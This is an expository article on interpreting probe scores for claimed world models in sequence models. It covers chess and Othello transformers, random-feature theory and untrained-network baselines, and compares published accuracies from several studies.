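# How much world state can be read from untrained networks and raw inputs

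## Probes, world state and the baselines they are compared with

Probing tests what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the intermediate numbers it computes, and trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict some fact about each input from those numbers. Researchers have recently used probes to argue that networks trained only on text, or only on lists of game moves, form an internal model of what the text or moves describe, such as a game board, a map, or the contents of a box in a story. The evidence is usually a high probe score, which means little unless we know what the same probe would score if the network contained no such model.

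Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million chess games written as plain move lists, then trained probes to identify what stands on each square of the board. The best probes got 99.6% of squares right in a 16-layer network and 99.1% in an 8-layer one. Probes on networks of the same two sizes with random weights still got about 75% right. Whatever produces the 75% is probably also available to probes on the trained networks, so the 99% cannot all count as evidence of what the networks learned in training.

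### What a probe reads

Most of the networks discussed here are sequence models. A sequence model takes a list of tokens, the units into which its designers cut the input, and predicts the next one. Karvonen's tokens are the single characters of a chess game record, which might begin 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, and there are 32 different characters in all. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the study of the board game Othello that Karvonen extends, uses one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Language models cut text into words and pieces of words.

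These models are transformers, and a transformer computes in stages. It first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token, the token embedding. This is layer 0, and at this point nothing about the neighbouring tokens has entered the vector. Every later layer adds to the vector at each position. Attention heads bring in information from the same and earlier positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the result. Slightly simplified from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, one layer does this:

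x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

A network's activations at one layer and one position are a vector, which has 512 numbers in the chess and Othello networks. Training adjusts the embedding table and the weights of all the layers until the final vector yields good predictions of the next token. An untrained network computes its vectors in the same way, but its embedding table and weights are random.

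World state means the facts about the situation that produced the input, such as what occupies each square of a game board, the latitude and longitude of a named city, or what a box holds after someone in a story has moved things around. Sometimes the input completely determines the world state. For example, an Othello board can be reconstructed from the list of moves and the rules of the game, so an untrained network could in principle carry all the information from the input needed to work out the board. A place name does not determine the place's coordinates. A network can learn them, or something correlated with them, only from its training text, so an untrained network can carry only the spelling of the name.

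In his survey of the method, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the network as a function f, its activations at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a second function g that maps f_l(x) to the property of interest. The researcher trains g and leaves f as it is. A linear probe only weights and sums the activations. Where the answer is one of several categories, it then turns the sums into probabilities:

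p = softmax(Wx)

A chess square can be in one of 13 categories (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours), so the weight matrix W holds 512 × 13 = 6,656 numbers per square. Karvonen trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares at each layer, with one set for White's moves and another for Black's. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

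The score comes from held-out items, which played no part in the probe's training. Karvonen used 10,000 games to train his probes and another 10,000 to test them. For categories the usual score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, or the error rate, which is the share that are wrong. For numerical targets such as latitude it is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

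R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for a probe that does worse than the mean. Suppose the latitudes of the test cities have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and the probe's root-mean-square error is 10 degrees. Then R² is 1 − 100/400, or 0.75. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score has no fixed meaning, because the input alone may reveal most of the answer on one dataset and almost none of it on another.

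### From decoding to representation

The inference at issue is that if a probe predicts the world state on held-out items, the activations must contain that state, and the network therefore represents it. Karvonen argues that a linear probe has little capacity of its own and that the state of a chess board is not a linear function of the input, so if the probe succeeds, the network must have transformed the moves into a linear representation of the board. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, finds the same inference from decoding to representation behind claims about places, dates, pain and emotions, and doubts that inference.

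Both of Karvonen's premises are matters of degree. A linear probe that cannot recover the whole board from a record of the moves may still recover a good part of it, and the probe's capacity grows with the number of activations it receives. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that with enough random features, a linear readout can recover a broad class of targets even though none of the features were learned. The premises make it unlikely that a near-perfect score comes from the probe alone, but they are much weaker evidence against that explanation when the score is 75% or the R² is 0.5.

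A probe can succeed for at least three reasons that have nothing to do with a learned model of the world. The first is that the answer may be easy to guess. A chess game starts with 32 of its 64 squares empty, and captures can only empty more of them, so someone who answers "empty" for every square without looking at the moves is right at least half the time. Some squares are even more predictable, such as a1, which nearly always holds a rook early in a game. A probe can learn these frequencies from its training examples, whatever the activations contain.

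A probe may also succeed because the answer is already in the input. In chess notation, Nf3 means that a knight moved to f3, and it is still there unless it has since moved or been captured. A probe can use any trace of the moves that remains in the activations. The clues in ordinary text are less direct, but a place name's spelling and the words around it both give some indication of where the place is. Barenholtz points out that places in one region tend to share terms for language, culture and weather, so vectors that record only which words occur together will be close for neighbouring places.

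The remaining possibility is that the probe itself learned the task, since it was trained on thousands of activations paired with the correct world state. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that as long as the activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Their remedy is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does. A held-out test shows that the probe has not simply memorised particular games, but a probe that had learned a general rule for turning moves into boards would also pass it easily.

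In practice the last two explanations are hard to separate, since a probe can only learn the task from what the activations retain of the input. In these explanations, the trained layers contribute nothing to the probe's accuracy. Even when none of the three explanations holds and the network does represent the world state, Belinkov notes that a probe shows only a correlation. To show that the network's predictions depend on the information, researchers need other experiments in which they alter the activations and observe the output.

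### What each baseline holds fixed

A baseline repeats the prediction with something taken away. Which rival explanation it tests depends on what it leaves in place.

| Baseline | What the prediction rests on | What stays the same | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | The most frequent answer | Test items and labels | The answer is easy to guess |
| Untrained network | Activations of a network with all weights random | Inputs, architecture, probe and its training | The answer is in the input, or the probe learned it |
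| Randomised-block network | Trained token embeddings passed through random layers | As above, plus the trained embeddings | The answer is in the tokens and their learned associations, or the probe learned it |
| Shuffled-weight network | Activations computed with the trained weights in scrambled order | As for the untrained network, plus the weight values | The answer is in the input, or the probe learned it |
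| Token embeddings | Layer 0 of the trained network | The trained embeddings and the probe | The answer is in the tokens and their learned associations |
| Static word vectors | One fixed vector per word, from a separate model | The words and the type of probe | Word associations are enough |
| Simple input features | For example, the set of moves played | Inputs and labels | The answer is in the input |

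The simplest constant guess gives one answer for everything. Nanda and colleagues used a more demanding guess, the most common colour for each Othello square at each point in the game, counted over 60,000 games. This comparison is fairer because a probe with separate weights for each square can learn the same regularities. R² already includes a comparison with a constant guess, since always predicting the mean scores zero.

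Beating a constant guess is a modest achievement for a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false positives in the study of neural networks, argues that a comparison with guessing does not distinguish structure that the model computes from structure already in its input. An untrained network helps to separate the two. A probe trained on its activations receives the same number of them, from the same games and with the same labels, so any probe that can reconstruct the board from a scrambled record of the moves could also do so here. The comparison is imperfect because random layers may scramble the input more than trained ones do, in which case the untrained score understates how much a probe could extract from the input alone.

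There are also several ways to make a network random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different interpretability tool, compares some of them. One is to use the network's starting weights. Another is to redraw every weight from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix it belongs to. Training may change the overall size of the weights a good deal, and size affects how activations grow from layer to layer, so the matched redraw removes a difference that has nothing to do with what the network learned. Redrawing the layers but keeping the trained token embeddings gives a randomised-block network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of this kind on place names, with 100 separate redraws because any single draw may be lucky or unlucky.

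Shuffling a trained network's weights preserves more than matching their mean and variance does, because it keeps every trained value, including the rare very large ones, and destroys only their arrangement. There is some evidence that what a network learns depends on this arrangement. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) found that permuting the weights within layers early in training cut image classifiers' performance to no better than that of the original random initialization. Shuffling the embedding table as well removes any learned associations between tokens from the baseline.

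Training produces the token embeddings as well as the layers, so a network may have learned something about the world even if a probe succeeds at layer 0. That success shows that a lookup table is enough, and that the claim about later processing needs other support. The difficulty of this test depends on the input. In a game record, the layer-0 vector contains only the latest token, which is one move or even one character, so a low score there is expected and is weak evidence about the input as a whole. Place names have a milder form of this problem, because most span several tokens and the last may be a meaningless ending. Barenholtz therefore also averages the embeddings over the whole name.

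Static word vectors such as GloVe and Word2Vec come from separate models that learn one vector per word from the words near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represents a name or sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order. Besides lacking a language model's layers, this baseline is trained on different text, and its vectors have 300 numbers, while those of the language models he probes have thousands. Since R² tends to rise with the number of features, he also compares the two after compressing both to 300 dimensions. He treats the static score as a lower bound on what can be predicted from word associations, because each word has one vector for all its senses, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

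Simple input features do without a network altogether. Garg's version starts from a declared description of the input, O, that leaves something out. For Othello, O records which player placed each disc but never works out which discs flipped as a result. For place names it counts short runs of letters. The best R² that any predictor could reach for a target T from O alone is

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

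that is, one minus the share of the variance that remains once O is known. Garg estimates it by fitting several kinds of predictor to O on the probe's own training items, and advises researchers to fix O before they look at any probe score. The advice matters because so much hangs on the choice. If O is the full list of Othello moves, the floor is 1 and no network can beat it, however it represents the board. If O leaves out too much, almost any network will look good.

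## Why an untrained network still carries readable information about its input

Random weights scramble a network's input without erasing it. They scramble every input in the same way, so a probe with thousands of training examples can learn to undo part of the scrambling. How much the probe can undo depends on the property it has to predict.

### From tokens to an average of tokens

The untrained Othello network's embedding table holds 60 random vectors of 512 numbers, one for each possible move. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, compared with 1 for identical vectors. So if we add up the embeddings of twenty moves, we can tell whether d3 was among them. If each embedding has length 1, the dot product of the sum with the embedding of d3 is about 1 if d3 was included and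 about 0 if it was not. The other moves typically shift this value by about 0.2. A trained linear probe can do better, because 60 random vectors in 512 dimensions are linearly independent, so some set of weights recovers each move's share of the sum exactly.

Attention produces sums of just this kind. A head scores each earlier position against the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the earlier vectors with those weights. In an untrained network all the scores are close to zero. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked out their size for a network with d = 768 dimensions, H = 12 heads and initial weights with a standard deviation σ of 0.02, as in the early GPT models. The variance of the scores is

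d²σ⁴/H = 768² × 0.02⁴ / 12 ≈ 0.0079

which is a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a typical attention weight lies within about 9% of an even split. Their simulations agree. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, give the same reason for treating attention at initialisation as uniform, and *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) also sets each of n weights to about 1/n. Each position therefore receives roughly the average of the tokens so far, multiplied by a random matrix that is the same for every game.

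This average makes up much of the result. The formulas of Chi and colleagues give the attention output at position m a variance of d²σ⁴/m, or 0.094/m, compared with 0.0004 for the current token's own embedding. Even at position 60, the average has about four times the variance of the embedding it is added to. Since a random square matrix almost always has an inverse, a linear probe on the first layer can recover which tokens have occurred.

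A plain average loses the order of the tokens, but a second layer recovers some of it. After the first layer, each position holds an average of the tokens up to and including it, so the second layer computes an average of averages, in which early tokens count for more. After 20 moves under exactly uniform attention, the first move has a weight of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20)/20, or 0.18, and the twentieth has a weight of 1/400, or 0.0025. Most transformers also add a position vector to each token embedding. Chi and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to estimate a token's position from an untrained, frozen transformer without these vectors, which was possible because the variance of the attention output shrinks as the position increases.

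The MLPs make activations for different inputs more alike. Li, Tong and colleagues fed 2,000 random sequences to an untrained 12-layer network and compared the activations at the last position. The average cosine similarity between different sequences was 0.46, compared with practically zero with attention alone and 0.25 with MLPs alone. The usual activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes all inputs in a shared direction. Attention then strengthens this effect, because averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and cancels much of the rest. A probe can subtract the shared direction with its constant term, but only about half of the vectors' squared length is then left to distinguish inputs, and a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will recover less from it.

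*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a randomly initialised transformer, two different inputs give different activations at the last position with probability one, so no information about the input is lost. For smooth activation functions, the difference between the two activation vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two inputs different activations. Training preserves this separation between inputs.

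So the activations of an untrained network determine the whole game record, and therefore the whole board. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the exact input from the activations at all positions by trying one candidate token after another until the network reproduces the observed vector. That procedure requires the network's weights and a search over the vocabulary, whereas a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

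### Switches: touched or on?

A toy example shows where a weighted sum stops working. Imagine a row of switches that all start off. The input is a list of presses, and each press flips one switch. Let n be the number of times a particular switch appears in the list. For every switch, an untrained layer with uniform attention supplies approximately n divided by the length of the list.

A linear probe can easily detect whether a switch has been touched by checking whether n, the number of times it has been flipped, is above a threshold between 0 and 1. Detecting whether the switch is on is harder because that depends on whether n is odd. A linear readout s(n) = wn + b that is positive when the switch is on and negative when it is off would need s(0) and s(2) to be negative and s(1) to be positive. This is impossible because s(1) is the average of s(0) and s(2). Adding the counts of the other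 switches does not help, since they have no bearing on this one.

The probe can still score well on the second question, depending on the data. If presses arrive at random and each switch gets half a press on average, most touched switches have been pressed exactly once. Answering "on" for every touched switch and "off" for the rest is then right 92% of the time, while always answering "off" is right 68% of the time. With an average of two presses per switch, the same rule is right only 63% of the time, against 51% for a constant guess. In the half-press case, a probe on an untrained network could beat a constant guess by 24 points even though neither the network nor the probe tracks whether each switch is on.

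Othello has both kinds of question. A square is occupied if a player has moved there or if it is one of the four central squares, which start occupied, so occupancy is linear in the token counts. A disc's colour is harder than the switch example, because a disc flips when a later move elsewhere traps it between two discs of the other colour, and whether that happens depends on the rest of the line.

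### What random nonlinear features add

The MLPs can make some of the harder questions linearly readable, even with random weights. A ReLU unit is flat up to some point and rises after it, and a weighted sum of several such units can go up and down repeatedly. For a switch with at most three presses,

on = n − 2·ReLU(n − 1) + 2·ReLU(n − 2)

gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3. A probe with access to these three features could read the switch's state perfectly without a hidden layer of its own. A random MLP does not supply exactly these features, since each of its units bends at a random place and responds to a random mixture of all the switches. With enough units, though, the probe can approximate the ones it needs by adding and subtracting others.

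Kutluozen and colleagues turn a classical result about random features into a proposition about probes. Let z(x) be the k facts to predict from an input x, and let f(x) consist of d random functions of the input, each drawn independently, with values no larger than K (and all divided by √d). Suppose that each fact can be written exactly as an average over all possible random functions, weighted by coefficients whose root-mean-square size is at most B. Then for any error ε and failure probability δ, if

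d ≥ kK²B² / (εδ)

there is, with probability at least 1 − δ, a linear probe W with

E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

With enough random features, the best linear probe's error will almost certainly fall below any limit we choose. The proof replaces the average over all random functions with an average over the d functions actually drawn. The expected squared error of this sample average is at most K²B²/d for each fact.

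The number of features needed depends strongly on B, which measures how hard a fact is to build from the random functions. For reading two facts with K = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4,000 features if B is 1 and 400,000 if B is 10. That many features is sufficient, but easy targets may need far fewer.

### A simulation, and three further measurements

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew everything about the data. The facts to recover were two numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fixed random map turned them into 256 cosine waves, which served as the input, and a two-layer ReLU network turned these into activations. They left some networks random and trained others, together with a linear readout, to output the two numbers. Some training runs used weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero. They then fitted linear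 probes to all the networks.

The probes on random networks improved steadily with width and reached an R² of about 1 at a width of roughly 100, where they matched the probes on trained networks. This case favours random features because only two numbers vary in the data, the targets are very smooth, and the 256 cosines are already random features of the kind the proposition describes. The simulation shows that a linear probe can score near-perfectly at a modest width without any learning, but it doesn't show how wide a network would need to be for a probe to recover something as intricate as a game board.

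Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements to tell the two kinds of network apart. In the extreme case, which they call a linear world model, a network's activations are a linear function of the chosen facts, apart from a small remainder.

*Reverse predictivity* runs the probe backwards and predicts the activations from the facts:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

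Here W_rev and the constant μ are the best linear fit. A high score means the facts account for most of the variation in the activations. A low score means most of that variation has no linear relation to the facts, which can happen even when a forward probe is perfect. For example, if a network held two facts exactly and 998 unrelated features, all with equal variance, the forward R² would be 1 and the reverse R² would be 2/1000.

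*Spectral concentration* is the share of variance in the network's leading principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, that is linear in the chosen facts. The calculation uses as many components as there are independent facts and scales them to equal variance. A score near 1 means that these components are almost entirely linear functions of the facts, while a low score means that they mostly vary with something else.

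*Out-of-distribution transfer* means training the probe under one condition and testing it under another. In the simulation, the probes were trained only on points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out. If the score stays high, the relation between activations and facts extends beyond the probe's training examples, but if it drops sharply, the probe relied on a pattern valid only for those examples.

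At a width of 1,024 the results were as follows.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

At this width, only reverse predictivity differs widely between random and trained networks. The random networks' spectral concentration was only 0.31 at a width of 64, but it rises with width, as does their transfer score. With two facts, the reverse score cannot exceed the share of variance in the two leading components, which is about 0.25 in the random network. The random network's score of 0.2 is therefore most of the attainable maximum, and it is low mainly because random features spread their variance over hundreds of directions. It is also close to the input's own score,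 since a linear function of the two numbers explains 0.245 of the variance of the 256 cosines.

A low score on these measurements rules out a linear world model of the chosen facts, but the network may still have learned them. The network trained without weight decay recovered both numbers perfectly and still left a fifth of its variance unexplained. A language model has to represent much more than a board, and it could devote a small part of its activations to the board and use that part constantly. Kutluozen and colleagues expect general-purpose networks to fall between the extremes, as the pretrained image models they tested did.

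### Why ordinary width does not yield every board

The proposition shows that a linear probe can read the whole board from a random network that is wide enough. The required width may be astronomically large, so the proposition doesn't establish this for networks of ordinary size. It also shows only that good probe weights exist, while training a probe means estimating them from a limited number of games.

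The number of activations limits how much a linear probe can read. A probe on 512 activations can produce only linear combinations of 512 functions of the input, plus a constant. Those 512 dimensions are enough to represent sixty facts of the form "this token has occurred". But there are 1,770 pairs of tokens, and if the facts about pairs were uncorrelated with one another, the average R² over all of them could not exceed 512/1,770, or 0.29. Under the same assumption, the limit for the 34,220 triples would be 0.015. These limits also apply to trained networks. However, training can devote dimensions to the few combinations that matter for predicting the next move, such as those that determine a disc's colour, whereas random weights favour no particular combination.

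Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a limit on approximating a single ReLU neuron with a weighted sum of random features, even when those features are themselves deep networks. If the neuron has large weights and its inputs are normally distributed, either the number of features or the size of the weights in the sum must grow exponentially with the input dimension. Ordinary gradient training can easily learn a single neuron, so a function that is simple for a trained network can be impractical to approximate with a random one. The theorem does not cover lists of game moves, which are discrete, so it gives no figure for Othello or chess.

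Yehudai and Shamir also show that random features suffice for polynomials of low degree, with a network size that grows exponentially with the degree. This suggests a rough ordering for untrained networks. Properties that depend on one token at a time should be easy to read, those that depend on a few tokens together should be partly readable, and those that depend on long chains of interacting moves should be mostly unreadable, except where an easier property happens to predict them.

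### Early results with random sentence encoders

Language-processing researchers found the same pattern a few years before anyone probed for game boards. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one or more vectors, and included untrained encoders for comparison. Most of the encoders were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and update their activations at each step. In one task, the probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It was right 88.8% of the time on an untrained LSTM, 58.3% on the same architecture trained to translate English into French, and 17.5% on one trained to reproduce its input, so training had made individual words harder to read. On tasks about sentence structure, the translation encoder did better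 than the untrained one, for instance by 51.7% to 46.2% on the depth of the parse tree.

These untrained encoders received word vectors that had already been trained on a large body of text, so they resemble a randomised-block network more than a fully untrained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors as well. Probes with one hidden layer predicted each word's part of speech and a much finer grammatical label from a set of 1,327. With the untrained LSTM, accuracy was 93.7% for part of speech and 85.4% for the finer label, compared with 97.0% and 93.1% for the best trained network. Always choosing the most common label for each word gave 89.9% and 71.6%.

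Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which labels went with which combinations of words. Two further experiments supported this. When they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, the untrained LSTM did better than every trained network. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, part-of-speech accuracy for the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% achieved by always choosing each word's most common label. The best trained network still reached 94.8%. With plenty of labelled data, a probe could make up for most of what the random network had not learned.

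In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested random encoders on practical tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. They used trained word vectors and three kinds of random encoder, the simplest of which multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results. Over ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Scores generally rose with the number of random features. This agrees with a 1965 theorem they cited, in which Thomas Cover showed that a linear rule is more likely to separate categories after a nonlinear map into more dimensions.

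The random encoders did best on tasks that depend on particular words and worst on those that depend on word order, as the account of averaging would predict. On detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, the simplest encoder was at chance with 49.8%, a random recurrent network reached 62.9%, and SkipThought reached 69.4%. Conneau and colleagues had earlier found that an untrained LSTM scored 73.3% on detecting a randomly substituted word, as well as trained ones did, and took this as a sign that the architecture itself had a useful bias. But the random LSTM of Wieting and Kiela scored 49.7% on the same task, which is about chance. The two set-ups differed in detail, and Wieting and Kiela warn that choices as minor as how to pad short sentences can favour one encoder over another.

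## Othello: board squares read from trained and untrained networks

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes.

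Once a square is filled it stays filled, so the list of moves is enough to tell which squares are filled, but a disc's colour can change many times. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports that a move in random games flips 2.2 discs on average. Working out the colours requires following the moves in order, because each flip depends on the colours left by earlier flips.

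### The networks and their probe scores

Li and colleagues trained eight-layer networks, called Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Nothing in the input described the shape of the board, so C4 and B4 were just two of the 60 tokens. They trained one network on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 human championship games.

On held-out games, the synthetic network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The new network's error rate was 0.02%.

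They then trained probes on each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates, in per cent:

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | MLP, untrained | MLP, championship | MLP, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
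| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, the standard deviation of each figure was at most 0.1 points.

Training the network reduced the best error rate only from 26.7% to 20.4% with linear probes, but from 25.4% to 1.7% with MLP probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network computes the board but represents it nonlinearly.

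The MLP results are also evidence that the probe had not learned the game by itself. The same kind of probe, trained in the same way on the untrained network, got a quarter of the squares wrong. Its hidden layer reduced the error by at most 2.5 percentage points on the untrained network, but by more than 20 at layer 7 of the synthetic network.

An MLP probe gets about 90% of squares right on the championship network, far more than on the untrained network but fewer than on the network trained on synthetic games. Yet there is evidence that the championship network does not track the board consistently. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarise a test by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa's team replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other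 legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The network trained on synthetic games did not have these problems.

Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for each square as a point in space and joined the points of neighbouring squares. The plots for the trained networks resembled the board's grid, and the plot for the untrained network was a jumbled version of the same grid. The researchers suggest that correlations between neighbouring squares may explain the shape, so a grid in the probe weights is weak evidence that a network has learned the board's geometry.

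### What the filled squares alone are worth

An untrained network's activations contain readable information about which moves have occurred, for the reasons given in the previous section. To estimate how accurate a probe could be with that information alone, suppose a predictor knows which squares are filled and guesses each disc's colour at random. It gets every empty square right and, on average, half of the filled ones wrong.

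The result depends on the share of filled squares, and Li and colleagues are inconsistent about it. In a passage about error rates, their main text gives 52.95% for a probe that always answers "empty", but a footnote gives the same guess an error rate of 47%. The rules of Othello support an error rate of about 53%. A board starts with 4 discs and gains one per move, so over the positions after moves 1 to 59 of a full game it holds 34 discs on average, which is 53% of the 64 squares.

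The coin-tossing predictor is then wrong on 26.5% of squares. If the footnote were right and 53% of squares were empty, it would be wrong on 23.5%. Both figures are simple estimates that do not appear in Li and colleagues' paper.

The first estimate is almost identical to the 26.7% error of the linear probe on the untrained network's first layer. Probes on deeper random layers do slightly worse, and the MLP probes do up to 1.1 points better. On the second estimate, all the probes on the untrained network do worse than the coin-tosser. On either estimate, information about which squares are filled is enough to explain the probes' scores.

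The linear probes on the synthetic network beat the first estimate by 6 points at best and the second by 3. Those on the championship network beat the first by 3 points and do no better than the second. Guessing each square's usual colour instead of flipping a coin would do somewhat better, so even these small margins may overstate how much a linear probe gained from the network's training.

### Mine, yours or empty

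The linear probes did badly because the squares were labelled black or white. Nanda and colleagues took the same synthetic network and classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Li and colleagues' finding that linear probes barely improve on the untrained network therefore held only for the black and white labels.

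A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations contain m and t separately, a linear probe can read either of them but cannot multiply them. Over many positions, "mine" is black about half the time and white the other half, so m on its own tells the probe almost nothing about the colour. The probe is left with the filled squares and a guess, which would give about 73.5% accuracy. An MLP probe can compute the product in its hidden layer, which is why it succeeded with the original labels.

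Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same effect in a network they trained themselves. Their linear probes reached at most 75.8% accuracy when squares were labeled black or white, but rose from 90.8% at layer 1 to 99.5% at layer 6 when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

Both groups also found attention heads that fit this account, some attending only to the moves of the player about to move and others only to the opponent's. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, these made up over 60% of the heads in the first layer and almost all of them in the third. An untrained network has no such heads. Its attention is nearly uniform, so it averages both players' moves together.

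Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell empty squares from filled ones. It was right 76.8% of the time on the token embeddings and 98.9% immediately after the first attention layer, before any MLP. The probe's direction for "empty" was nearly opposite to the direction the first attention heads use to record that a move has occurred, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. So the trained network gets the easy part of the board, which squares are filled, by copying the moves, much as an untrained network does without being trained to. Evidence that it does more than copy moves has to come from the colours of the pieces.

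### Two untrained baselines that disagree

If researchers change the labels after seeing a poor result, readers may suspect that any network would score well with the new ones. Probing an untrained network with the same labels would test this, but the published figures for untrained networks conflict.

Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a randomly initialised network was right only 34 to 37% of the time. Li and colleagues' figures for an untrained network of the same architecture correspond to 71 to 73%. The difference in labels does not explain this gap, because always answering "empty" would be right at least 47% of the time, which is more than 35%. The 35% is also far below the 61.8% accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' frequency guess for each square and time step, and close to the one in three expected from guessing at random among three answers.

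Nanda and colleagues' paper does not explain the low score in its text or appendices. Whatever the cause, the score is not a valid estimate of how much of the board can be read from an untrained network, and the gap of more than 60 points between it and 99.6% is not a valid measure of the effect of training.

Brodjian and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained networks of the same design on 18 million games and fitted the same probes, with the "mine" and "yours" labels, to trained and untrained versions. Their score, Probe Skill, is the share of errors a probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common state. A linear probe scored 0.975 on the trained network and 0.577 on the untrained one, and an MLP probe scored 0.976 and 0.583.

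We can roughly convert these scores into accuracies. The simple guess must be wrong on between 38% and 53% of squares, because it can do no better than Nanda and colleagues' guess, which also uses the time step, and no worse than always answering "empty". The linear probe's accuracy is therefore 78 to 84% on the untrained network and about 99% on the trained one. The untrained figure is a little above Li and colleagues' 73% and far above 35%.

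When squares are labeled "mine" and "yours", reading the board linearly from the untrained network still produces errors, and training removes nearly all of them. The labels alone therefore don't make the whole board linearly readable from every network.

### The move list as a stronger baseline

Brodjian and colleagues also trained probes directly on the list of moves so far, with no network in between. This baseline is harder to beat than the untrained network, because the untrained network's random layers blur the order of the moves. The list of moves is a much wider input than a vector of activations, so they used 170,000 games to keep the probes from overfitting. A linear probe on the raw moves scored 0.792 and an MLP probe 0.809, compared with 0.58 for the untrained network.

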